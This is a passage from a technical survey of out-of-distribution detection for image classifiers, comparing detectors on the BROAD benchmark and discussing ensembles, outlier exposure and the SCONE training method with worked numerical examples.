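| New classes | iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O | not on the list | OOD |
| Adversarial perturbations | PGD, AutoAttack | unchanged | deviated |
| Synthetic images | BigGAN, Stable Diffusion | usually the class requested | deviated, if shifted at all |
| Corruptions | defocus blur, noise, snow, brightness | unchanged while recognisable | deviated |
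| Several known objects | CoComageNet | more than one | unclear |

New classes and most of the corruptions fit the scheme easily, although BROAD applies the corruptions at full strength, which may make some images unrecognizable. Adversarial images count as deviated inputs because they keep their labels. But no pixel changes by more than 5% of its range, so a person would hardly notice the difference.

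Synthetic images fit less well, because a generated picture of a dog still shows a dog and may have nothing wrong with it. The ResNet-50 correctly classified 88.6% of the pictures from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet-1K, compared with 74.2% of real photographs. A system that should accept only genuine photographs would still need to flag such pictures because of their origin. Stable Diffusion was given prompts containing class names, and the ResNet-50 assigned only 47.4% of its pictures to the intended class. Some of these errors may come from the generator. For example, ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey, but a prompt that asks for a kite may well produce a picture of the toy.

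The hardest group to place contains photographs of several known objects, such as a dog beside a cat. A classifier that must choose one label can name only one of them. Guille-Escuret and colleagues count either answer as wrong. In their example, a system that looks for dangerous objects might label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat" and pass it as safe. If an answer has to cover the whole picture, no label is correct and the input is OOD. But a classifier that could return two labels might handle the same picture easily, whereas if it had been trained only on digits, it still could not label a shirt correctly.

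To build this group, they matched 17 classes in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with ImageNet classes of the same name. At least one match is wrong, because COCO's kites are toys and ImageNet's are birds. They kept photographs with at least two of these classes and chose the 2,000 in which the second-largest class took up the most space. Each of the 2,000 COCO photographs in a control set contains only one of the 17 classes. Most scores were close to 50% on the control set, so a much higher or lower score on the main set is mostly due to the additional objects.

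### What carries over from new classes

The table shows the AUROC for separating each group from ordinary ImageNet photographs with the ViT. A detector should reject all five groups. DICE computes the energy after discarding the less important weights of the classifier's last layer. The ensemble in the bottom row is the benchmark's own method.

| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several objects | Average |
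|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Energy | 95.5 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| DICE | 55.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 61.2 | 72.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
| Ensemble | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

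ViM detects new classes very well but does little better than guessing on adversarial images. Its 56.9% on those images averages two attacks, each computed once against the ViT itself and once against the ResNet-50. When PGD targeted the ViT, the classifier got fewer than 1% of the images right and ViM scored 26.7%, so it usually rated an attacked image as more normal than an untouched one. ViM relies partly on the logits, so an attack that makes the classifier very confident can mislead it, as happened to MSP in the TASTE tests. ViM also checks for unusual directions in the embedding, but this evidently wasn't enough to detect the attack, perhaps because the attack moved the embedding along directions that the classifier already uses.

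The Mahalanobis score averaged over all layers did much better on the same PGD images, with 78.5%. PGD looks for a wrong output, and nothing in the attack keeps the embeddings in earlier layers close to those of ordinary photographs. An attacker who knows about the detector can add that requirement. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, did so by altering outliers to minimise

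$$\lambda D_h(x) + \ell(f(x), T)$$

where D_h is the detector's distance, ℓ is the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong class T, and λ sets the balance between them. Between 89% and 97% of the altered images from four datasets got past a Mahalanobis detector. BROAD's attacks ignore the detector, so its adversarial results apply only to attackers who don't know about it or don't try to evade it.

The all-layer score was also the best on corruptions, with 95.6% against 83.3% for the last layer alone. Most of this sensitivity must come from the layers between the first and the last, which the last-layer score ignores. Although blur and noise disturb the edges and colours that a network's early layers respond to, the ViT's first block alone scored only 31.5% on corruptions, and 7.0% on snow. On new classes, the all-layer score was 8 points lower than the last-layer score, probably because the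 earlier layers carry less information about class.

High sensitivity to corruption isn't always useful, as Guérin and colleagues found with brightened photographs. In BROAD, the ViT still classified 76% of the brightened photographs correctly, but the all-layer score separated them from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 86.3%.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested whether detectors could separate corrupted images that the classifier got wrong from clean images that it got right. The detectors ranked much as before, and the researchers concluded that there may be no need to choose between detecting shifts and detecting errors. But this error test leaves out the corrupted images that the classifier gets right, where the two aims conflict. The all-layer score reached 99.1% in the error test for corruptions, but on ordinary photographs it detected errors with an AUROC of only 54.9%, compared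 with 89.2% for MSP. Its success in the error test must therefore have come mainly from recognising corruption.

Synthetic images divide the scores differently. With the ResNet-50, ViM scored 74.1% on Stable Diffusion pictures and 32.5% on BigGAN pictures, while GradNorm scored 55.5% and 75.7%. BigGAN learned from the same photographs as the classifier and seems to produce very typical examples of each class, so a score that flags weak evidence for a class rates its pictures as more normal than real photographs. ViM's average of 53.3% is close to chance because it responds strongly to both generators but in opposite directions.

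The results also depend on the classifier. The last-layer Mahalanobis score had the best average of the single scores with the ViT, but the third-worst with the ResNet-50 (62.2%). Part of the difference comes from ImageNet-O, whose makers chose images of new classes because a ResNet-50 classified those images with high confidence. MSP scored 28.6% on ImageNet-O with the ResNet-50 and 82.3% with the ViT.

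### Why two known objects can look normal

Suppose a digit classifier receives an image with a 7 and a 1 side by side, and produces a logit of 6 for both and 0 for the other eight digits. The MSP is 403.4/814.9, or 0.50, so MSP flags the image, as it did the awkward 7 that resembled a 1. Energy combines the contributions of both high logits, so −E(x) rises from 6.07 for the clean 7 to 6.70, and the image scores as more normal than a single clean digit.

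In BROAD, energy was only slightly behind MSP with the ViT, but 6 points behind with the ResNet-50. Two real objects therefore seldom produce two full-strength logits. They share the space in the photograph, so each probably provides weaker evidence than it would alone.

Distance scores have a different problem because a point between two classes can look normal. If two class centres are 2 units apart along a direction with variance 1, a point halfway between them has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 from each along that direction, the same as the average for a class's own members. This could explain a score near 50%, but the all-layer score was 26.1%, so it usually rated photographs with several objects as more normal than ordinary ones. COCO's photographic style is not the main reason, because the score on the control set was 46.7%. The first and last layers are not the reason either,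 because each scored 63.4% on its own. One possibility is that the middle layers average out the features of a busy photograph's different parts, so the photograph departs less from the centre in any one direction.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, showed the difference between confidence and distance with two small datasets of points on a plane. In the first, the outliers lie far from both the training points and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident further from its boundary, so MSP scored 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point scored 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary, near a few stray training points. MSP scored 100% and distance scored 32.5%. Attacked images resemble the outliers in the first dataset because they lie far inside the region of a wrong class, and photographs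 of two objects resemble those in the second.

The same disagreement occurs within a single kind of shift. Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairs of datasets, always with new classes as the outliers. The Mahalanobis score beat MSP on 14 pairs but lost on the other two. Another detector, ODIN, divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters each image to raise the classifier's confidence. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full training data, but on only three with a tenth of it. They attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix that Mahalanobis uses, which takes many examples to estimate.

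### A density over eight scores

Since different scores fail on different groups, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined several of them. For the ViT, they computed eight scores for each image and treated them as a vector s. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

$$p(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(s;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

Each component has a weight π_i, a centre μ_i and a covariance matrix Σ_i. The detector rejects an image if p(s) is low. The researchers fitted the mixture to correctly classified images from a held-out set of 45,000 ImageNet photographs, so the method needs no outliers. They chose scores that were not too strongly correlated with one another, and preferred those that were better at detecting errors on ordinary images.

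The mixture can flag an unusual combination of scores even if each score looks normal on its own. Suppose two scores each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is 4.5/1.9, or 2.4. If one is 1.5 and the other is −1.5, it is 4.5/0.1, or 45, because the two scores are usually close to each other on clean images. An image with very high classifier confidence and a large embedding distance might produce such an unusual combination.

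A density model can also flag scores that look unusually normal. When PGD targeted the ViT, ODIN's AUROC was 11.9%, so the attacked images usually scored as more normal than ordinary photographs. A threshold on ODIN would accept them, but a mixture fitted to clean images can give such extreme scores a low probability. The ensemble's AUROC on these images was 73.7%.

The mixture averaged 84.4% over the five groups, against 77.6% for the best individual score. It beat all the individual scores only on synthetic images and photographs of several objects, in both cases by less than a point. The rest of its advantage comes from not doing very badly on any group. In a comparison of mixture sizes, ten Gaussians averaged 83.7%, only slightly more than the 82.9% for a single Gaussian.

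With the ResNet-50, the best ensemble averaged 73.9%, which is 1.9 points above SHE, the best single score in the results. SHE compares an embedding with stored patterns for the predicted class. The gain of 4.04 points over earlier methods that Guille-Escuret and colleagues report is the gap to ReAct. The full ensemble for the ViT takes about 11.5 times as long as ordinary classification. A version with five scores that are quick to compute adds only 25% to the running time and averages 82.7%.

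The ensemble combines the detectors' scores into one density estimate and rejects any input whose scores are improbable. It rejects images of a blurred dog, an unknown animal and a dog beside a cat in the same way, so its output doesn't show which of them to repair. Keeping the scores separate might help identify the kind of shift, as a later method called DISC attempts to do.

### When the outlier is corrupted too

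BROAD corrupts only images of known classes, but a dirty lens also blurs objects that the classifier has never seen. Song and colleagues tested detectors on corrupted outliers, using a CIFAR-10 classifier and 22 corruptions, with each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of the classifier's own test images. The Mahalanobis detector missed 10.8% of clean outliers from VOC12, a collection of object photographs, and 7.3% of those from ImageNet. Blur and geometric changes raised both figures about fivefold, even though a corrupted outlier is unfamiliar in two ways and might be expected to be easier to detect. The same corruptions slightly reduced misses on MNIST digits and on a set of photographs from the internet.

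CIFAR-10's tiny photographs already look blurry, which may be why blurred outliers resemble them more than sharp ones do. In a system like InputReflector, blur could therefore move an outlier, such as a picture of a shirt, below the upper threshold and into the range of inputs that the system tries to repair.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* applied 15 corruptions at full strength to images of both known and unknown classes. ViM's AUROC on ImageNet fell from 87.6% with clean images to 30.3% with corrupted ones, so when given a corrupted image from a known class and one from an unknown class, it rated the unknown one as more normal about 70% of the time. MSP fell much less, from 86.9% to 72.8%. ViM stores information about the training embeddings, and corruption presumably moves the embeddings of test images away from them.

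The embeddings still contained enough information to tell known classes from unknown ones. When the researchers used the true labels to draw a line from the average embedding of the outliers to that of the known classes, the two groups separated well along it, even under corruption. Their detector, DART, tries to find this line without labels. It uses MSP to divide an initial batch of images into probably known and probably unknown, and averages the embeddings in each group to obtain two prototypes. It then scores every new image by

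$$1 - \frac{d_I}{d_I + d_O}$$

where d_I and d_O are the distances to the known and unknown prototypes. An image at distances 2 and 6 scores 0.75. After each batch, DART divides the images again and moves the prototypes, so that they follow a change in the weather or the camera. Its average AUROC was 96.1% on clean images and 89.1% on corrupted ones.

DART depends on outliers arriving in batches and having something in common. In the main tests, half of every batch was outliers from a single dataset. When outliers from five datasets were mixed together, its AUROC fell to 68.1%. It is therefore better suited to a camera that repeatedly films the same unfamiliar vehicle than to a monitor that checks isolated images.

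### Are newer detectors more consistent?

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 21 detectors on a ResNet-50 in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used BROAD's adversarial images, synthetic images and photographs of several objects, and added ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. A simple variant of MSP that divides the logits by a constant before computing the probabilities had the best average, 71.7%.

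Individual detectors were as uneven as before. ViM scored 87.9% on the renditions in ImageNet-R but 38.3% on BigGAN pictures. GradNorm had the best score on BigGAN pictures, 75.6%, but scored 51.1% on photographs of several objects. No detector exceeded 59% on ImageNet-V2, but this does not count much against them because its photographs are supposed to resemble the original test set.

Mondal and colleagues present their own detector, PLF, as more consistent. It passes each value in the embedding through a function made of straight-line segments before computing the energy, and its settings come from a search that uses pictures of new classes. PLF came second, averaging 71.2% against 69.0% for plain energy. About two-thirds of that gain comes from BigGAN pictures, where PLF scored only 54.0%.

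Other detectors use vision-language models such as CLIP. They write each known class as a phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", and compare the image's embedding with each phrase's embedding. If no phrase matches well, the image probably belongs to a new class. Some detectors add phrases for things outside the known classes and reject an image that matches one of these better than it matches any known class. Because the comparison uses the meaning of the class names, one might expect it to depend less on the image's style.

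*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared nine such detectors, and the best one changed from test to test. The table gives the AUROC for three of them. "Familiar tests" combines iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. In ImageNet-X, the new classes are closely related to the known ones. For example, dalmatian is a known class and Great Pyrenees is a new one. ImageNet-FS-X adds style changes to both known and new classes. The last two columns use automatic-camera photos of animals and satellite photos of buildings.

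| Detector | Familiar tests | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| NegLabel | 94.8 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| NegPrompt | 92.7 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |

NegPrompt, which learns its additional phrases from a few labelled images, was the best of the nine on ImageNet-X and the worst on wildlife. All nine lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points when the style changed, and none exceeded 57% on satellite images. CLIP-based detectors therefore do well on the tests most papers report, but their results on other tests are no more predictable than those of other detectors.

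The evidence on corruption is mixed. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that these detectors stayed fairly stable under common image noise. But in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, MCM fell from 96.4% to 81.4% in a test that corrupted both known classes and outliers. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues describe stability under limited noise, while the other test used every corruption at maximum strength. MCM still did better in that test than MSP on an ordinary classifier.

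Lee and colleagues also found that changing the wording of the phrases could alter the results considerably, even when the new wording served the same purpose, and that errors in the text did more damage than noise in the image. Image-only detectors don't have this weakness. A developer who uses a detector that relies on phrases has to test the phrases as well as the images.

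## Training on example outliers: what carries over to new ones

Guille-Escuret and colleagues left detectors trained on example outliers out of BROAD, but such training could be useful. A network trained only on digits may be unable to represent what makes a shirt different, and a few thousand pictures of other things might teach it to. However, a deployed system will also receive outliers that resemble none of the examples. InputReflector, for instance, learned its distance from blur alone and did poorly on rotated photographs.

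### What a classifier has no reason to learn

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier learns only what separates its classes from one another, because its training doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else.

They demonstrated this by training a ResNet-18, a small standard network, on three classes from CIFAR-10 (airplanes, cats and trucks). It labelled about 95% of the test images correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the embeddings overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Fur and a face, which dogs also have, are probably enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck.

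Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried to keep such cases out of ImageNet-OOD, because a dog is arguably an unusual cat for a network like this one. Li and colleagues count the result as a failure, and a user would probably agree, because none of the three labels is right for a dog, whatever the network has learned.

Confidence scores can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues trained another small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks. In-distribution images also commonly get low confidence, so low confidence is a poor sign that no label fits. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several of its classes, so a classifier is reasonably unsure which label to choose. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from the new classes of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

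Uncertainty about the network itself is also a flawed signal for detecting outliers, because it reflects a shortage of training data and so shrinks as the data grows. One way to measure it is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task, and check how much they disagree about an image. Li and colleagues trained a layer that represents this kind of uncertainty to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. It became worse at detecting outliers as they gave it more training images, even though an outlier such as a cat still belonged to none of the three classes.

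### Finding the directions that matter

A detector can perform poorly even when the embeddings contain the information it needs. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings labelled "known" or "outlier", and tested it on other embeddings from the same two sets. They call it an oracle because it has seen examples of the outliers, which a real detector would have to find without examples. They treat its shortfall from an AUROC of 100% as an error that no detector using those embeddings could avoid. Strictly, this limit applies only to linear classifiers, since a curved boundary might separate the two groups better.

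Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they use directions in the embedding that don't help distinguish outliers from ordinary images. Suppose an embedding has 100 independent directions, each with a variance of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of ordinary images averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. Outliers centered 4 units away along one direction average 116, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the detector used only that direction, ordinary images would average 1 and the outliers 17.

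Li and colleagues looked for the useful directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the known images and the outliers together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the best result. Across four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

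With one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved the detection of ImageNet-OOD but made the detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. This would be expected if textures differ from photographs of known objects in other ways than new objects do. A developer who discards the directions that seem irrelevant to one set of outliers may therefore discard directions needed to detect another. ViM and a variant of the Mahalanobis score select directions using the training data alone, but they brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

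Larger networks did better, but performance improved slowly with size. ViT-G/14, the largest of the twelve networks Li and colleagues compared, had learned its features from a huge collection of unlabelled internet images. With this network, the oracle still fell more than 5 points short of 100% on ImageNet-OOD. When MSP accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, it also accepted 56% of the new-class images with ViT-G/14, compared with 83% with a ResNet-18.

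Some networks improved suddenly because their earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, the source of the pictures in ImageNet-OOD, so they had already learned from images of the supposedly new classes. This is a form of training on example outliers, even if nobody intended it, and the resulting scores are little evidence of how well the networks would detect classes that are missing from ImageNet-21K.

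Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap between detectors and a linear classifier with access to outliers. The classifier used measurements of how a network's embedding moved when parts of the network were switched off. In 19 tests, it separated known inputs from outliers with an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector fitted only to known inputs closed the gap. For scientific papers, one class of scanned documents, the classifier scored 95.9% and a detector based on the same measurements scored 81.8%.

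An oracle can separate any two groups that look different, including two known classes, so its success does not show that one of them is OOD. In one of Balachandran's tests, the outliers were memos, which the network had trained on. The linear classifier used as the oracle separated them perfectly, while the detector scored 32.6% because it correctly rated memos as normal. After Balachandran removed memos from training and refitted everything, the detector scored 91.1%.

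### An extra class for everything else

An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these", and the obvious remedy is to add one. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class, "other". When tested on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100, it assigned bottles and cans to "other", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice.

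This happens because the network was trained to separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers, and almost any sign of an animal was enough to do that. A hamster shares those signs with a porcupine, so it falls on the porcupine's side of the boundary.

Li and colleagues compared the classes by using the language model BERT to measure how similar their names are. This is a rough measure, since the word "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" because of computers, although CIFAR-100's mice are animals. Hamsters have no such connection, and they failed too. Two example classes are also very few, and a broader selection would surely do better. But it would have to include something like every kind of outlier the system might receive, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic for a self-driving car.

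*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares methods on images of plant diseases. It describes an extra class as an upper bound "of sorts" when the outliers are known and labelled in advance. The hamster experiment suggests how far below that bound a detector may fall on other outliers. Adding an output to a classifier already adapted to plant diseases also disrupted its features, so the researchers had to start again from a network trained on ImageNet.

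### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure avoids the extra output. It trains the classifier to name the correct class for known images and to spread its probability evenly over all classes for example outliers. Li and colleagues write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\,\ell_{CE}(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\,\ell_{CE}(f(x'),y_u)$$

where D_in is the labelled training set, D_out is the set of outliers, y_u gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and ℓ_CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the desired ones. The constant α sets the weight of the outliers. Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a probability of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others. The outlier's cross-entropy is 4.15. An even spread lowers it to 2.30, the smallest possible value. After training, MSP can serve as the detection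 score.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which introduced the method, reports that what the network learns from the example outliers also helps it detect outliers from other distributions. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using TIN-597, a diverse set of photographs, as the example outliers. Detection improved on most of six sets of new classes, including street numbers, textures and scenes, but not on MNIST.

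Handwritten digits are usually classed as about as far from CIFAR-10 as an image can be. But the example outliers were photographs, and the network apparently learned nothing from them that it could apply to white strokes on a black background. The two findings are compatible if outlier exposure generalises from some photographs to others but much less reliably to other kinds of picture.

The training also lowered accuracy on deviated images by more than 10 points. Li and colleagues measured this on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and two other collections of photographs with the same classes, averaging over three training runs. Accuracy on ordinary images fell as well. The example outliers did not include deliberately corrupted pictures of known classes, so the harm must have spread from the images on which the network learned to be uncertain. A noisy photograph of a dog has lost some of the evidence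 for "dog", and a network trained to be unsure about a wide range of images may no longer label it correctly. Outlier exposure can therefore make a digit classifier better at refusing a shirt but worse at reading a blurred 7.

Some recent variants are designed to reduce this conflict. *AOE* (2026) replaces the even spread with a softened version of the network's own prediction, computed by dividing the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying softmax. If an outlier has logits of 3, 1 and 0 for three classes, the ordinary probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With T = 2, the target becomes 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, whereas outlier exposure would use a third for each. If an outlier resembles one class, the target can then preserve some of that resemblance. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a suitable finite temperature reduces the separation between known images and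 outliers less than an even spread does.

More example outliers do not necessarily solve the problem. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a test that used 100 ImageNet-1K classes as the known classes and 800 others as outliers. On several other datasets, outlier exposure reached an average AUROC of 85.8%, but its FPR95 was 69.2%. The paper's variant, RecOE, lowered FPR95 to 63.6% and raised the classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.9%, but its AUROC was 5 points lower. Which detector is better depends on the threshold an operator needs.

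### Learning from what the system receives

Instead of guessing which outliers will occur, a developer could collect the images that arrive after deployment. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, assume that these images come from a mixture of all three kinds:

$$P_{wild}=(1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{in}+\pi_c\,P_{covariate}+\pi_s\,P_{semantic}$$

Here π_c is the share of deviated inputs and π_s the share of OOD inputs. If π_c is 0.5 and π_s is 0.1, about 400 of 1,000 images are ordinary, 500 are deviated and 100 are OOD. Such images cost nothing to collect, and they show the shifts the system actually encounters. But they have no labels, so the training method cannot tell a blurred 7 from a shirt in advance.

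WOODS, an earlier method, assumes that the mixture contains only ordinary and OOD images. It raises the energy of as many mixture images as possible above zero, which marks them as OOD, while keeping most labelled training images below zero. This causes errors if the mixture also contains deviated images. Once the energy of the clean 7s is just below zero, WOODS can improve its objective by pushing the energy of the blurred 7s above zero. Raising the energy lowers the logits of every class, including the correct one, and the classifier starts to mislabel the blurred digits.

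Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, requires the labelled images to lie well below zero. It chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

$$\begin{aligned}\min_\theta\ & \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\{E_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\le 0\}\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{E_\theta(x_j)\ge \eta\}\le\alpha\\ & \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}(x_j)\ne y_j\}\le\tau\end{aligned}$$

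The images x̃_i come from the unlabelled mixture and the images x_j from the labelled training set. The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first line minimises the share of the mixture that the detector accepts. The second allows at most a share α of the labelled images to have an energy above the margin η, which is negative. The third limits the classifier's errors on the labelled images to τ. Setting η to zero gives WOODS.

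In the earlier example, a clean 7 had an energy of −6.07. That satisfies WOODS, but with a margin of −10 the network must lower the energy by nearly 4 more. If a blurred 7 has similar features, lowering the clean 7's energy tends to lower the blurred 7's too. No labelled image has features similar to the shirt's, so the shirt's energy can rise.

Training runs as follows:

1. Bai and colleagues start from a network already trained on CIFAR-10. They use half of the dataset as labelled images and put the other half into the mixture.
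2. At each step they draw 128 labelled images and 128 images from the mixture.
3. They compute the energy of all of them, and the classification loss of the labelled ones.
4. They replace the all-or-nothing counts with smooth functions that training can follow, and add penalties that grow when the network violates a constraint.
5. They update the network, and repeat this for 100 passes through the data.

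They allow 5% of the labelled images to miss the margin, and let the classification loss rise to at most twice its starting value. They choose the margin η without labels for the mixture, by trying several values and measuring how much of a held-out part of the mixture the detector rejects. With no margin, it rejected 58.5%, close to the 60% that was either deviated or OOD. At a margin of −10, it rejected 17.3%, much closer to the 10% that was OOD. They choose the margin at which this drop occurs.

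### What SCONE gains and what it costs

In the main test, the deviated images were CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise, and the OOD images were house numbers from SVHN. The table compares SCONE with detectors trained only on CIFAR-10 and with methods trained on the same mixture.

| Method | Learned from mixture | Accuracy, deviated | Accuracy, ordinary | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
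| MSP | no | 75.1 | 94.8 | 48.5 | 91.9 |
| Energy | no | 75.1 | 94.8 | 35.6 | 91.0 |
| Mahalanobis | no | 75.1 | 94.8 | 12.9 | 97.6 |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 37.6 | 94.7 | 0.8 | 99.8 |
| WOODS | yes | 52.8 | 94.9 | 2.1 | 99.5 |
| SCONE | yes | 84.7 | 94.7 | 10.9 | 97.8 |

Outlier exposure detects the house numbers almost perfectly, but its accuracy on noisy photographs is half that of the original network. It treats the whole mixture as outliers, so the network also learns to be uncertain about noisy photographs of known classes. This is a harsher test than Li and colleagues' experiment, which used separately chosen outliers. SCONE is almost 10 points more accurate on noisy photographs than the original network.

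This improvement comes with weaker detection. SCONE accepts about five times as many house numbers as WOODS does, and its advantage over the Mahalanobis score, which needed no outliers, is small. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SCONE was 65.3% accurate on noisy photographs, compared with 44.5% for WOODS, but its FPR95 was also higher, at 27.1% compared with 10.5%.

SCONE can be worse than WOODS at detecting outliers while being barely more accurate on corrupted images. Bai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with 19 types of corruption. For frosted-glass blur, SCONE's accuracy was 69.3%, against 38.2% for WOODS. For defocus blur, SCONE's accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than WOODS's 94.8%, and its FPR95 was 11.2%, against 0.9% for WOODS.

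### Shifts that are missing from the mixture

Each of these tests used the same type of corruption and the same source of OOD images in the mixture and in the test, so the 19 results do not show whether SCONE would help with a new corruption. Bai and colleagues came closest to testing this when they varied the share of noisy images in the mixture and always tested on noisy images.

| Share of noisy images | WOODS, accuracy on noisy images | SCONE, accuracy on noisy images | SCONE, FPR95 |
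|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.4 | 76.5 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 73.7 | 78.3 | 10.6 |
| 20% | 65.6 | 80.7 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 52.8 | 84.7 | 10.9 |
| 90% | 52.8 | 86.2 | 13.7 |

When the mixture contained no noisy images, SCONE scored only 1.5 points above the original network's 75.1%, so most of its gain depends on seeing the shift during training. This comparison is uncertain because the paper gives a margin of −10 for the whole experiment in one place, but in another it describes choosing the margin separately for each share of noisy images. The low FPR95 in the top row would be consistent with a weaker margin, which might have hidden some of the benefit.

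The theory behind SCONE might lead one to expect more. Consider two classes, and let g(x) be the difference between their logits. Assume that every deviated image has an ordinary counterpart with the same label whose features lie less than δ away, and that g changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If all the ordinary images are correctly classified and have an energy below η, Bai and colleagues prove that every deviated image gets the right label when

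$$\eta < -\log 2-\tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$$

The proof works because an energy below η means the size of g must exceed −2η − 2 log 2. When η = −4, this bound is 6.61. If Lδ is 6, moving to the deviated image can reduce the size of g by at most 6, so the correct class stays ahead by at least 0.61.

The mixture plays no part in this argument, so the guarantee should hold equally well for a shift that was missing from training. However, L is not fixed in practice. A network can satisfy a stricter margin by multiplying all its logits by a constant, which increases L by the same factor and changes none of its answers. The proof therefore does not explain why noisy images in the mixture help so much. They may help because networks of this type rescale their features using averages over each training batch, and these averages adjust to noise when the batch includes noisy images, but Bai and colleagues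 did not test this.

The mixture of images a deployed system receives may also change over time. Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Temp-SCONE* that SCONE's performance drops considerably when the images move to a new domain. Their extension tracks the classifier's confidence from one period to the next and penalises certain changes, such as a fall in confidence on ordinary images. It improved results on datasets that change gradually, but only matched SCONE on a sequence of unrelated datasets. Their procedure also takes the deviated images as a separate input, although in an unlabelled stream there would be no record of which images are deviated. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes related work that adds active learning, in which people label some of the incoming images. This could help when conditions change, but the data would no longer be free.

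### From one change of style to another

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) provides the direct transfer test that SCONE lacks. Unlike SCONE, its method is designed to detect every deviated image, including those the classifier gets right. It uses positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a detector on labelled examples of one group and an unlabelled mixture of that group and another. For ImageNet, it used 1,000 photographs known to be ordinary and 14,000 unlabelled images, half of them deviated.

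The S-PUNA method takes embeddings from the middle of a vision transformer. It puts the unlabelled images closest to the known ordinary photographs in one set and those furthest away in another. It then compares each remaining image's distances to its nearest neighbours in the two sets, adds the clearest cases to each set, and repeats. Finally, it trains a small network on the labels it has assigned.

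The method has to stop before it adds ordinary photographs to the deviated set. It stops when the set's spread becomes less even across directions, which Gabetni and colleagues measure as a drop in entropy. A small number of misplaced ordinary photographs doesn't always lower this entropy, although they offer a proof that it does. Suppose both groups have a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another, and their centres lie 3 apart along the narrower direction. Replacing a tenth of the deviated set with ordinary images raises the smaller variance to 1.81, which makes the spread more even, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.45. The rule therefore has no general guarantee, though the results suggest it may still work well in practice.

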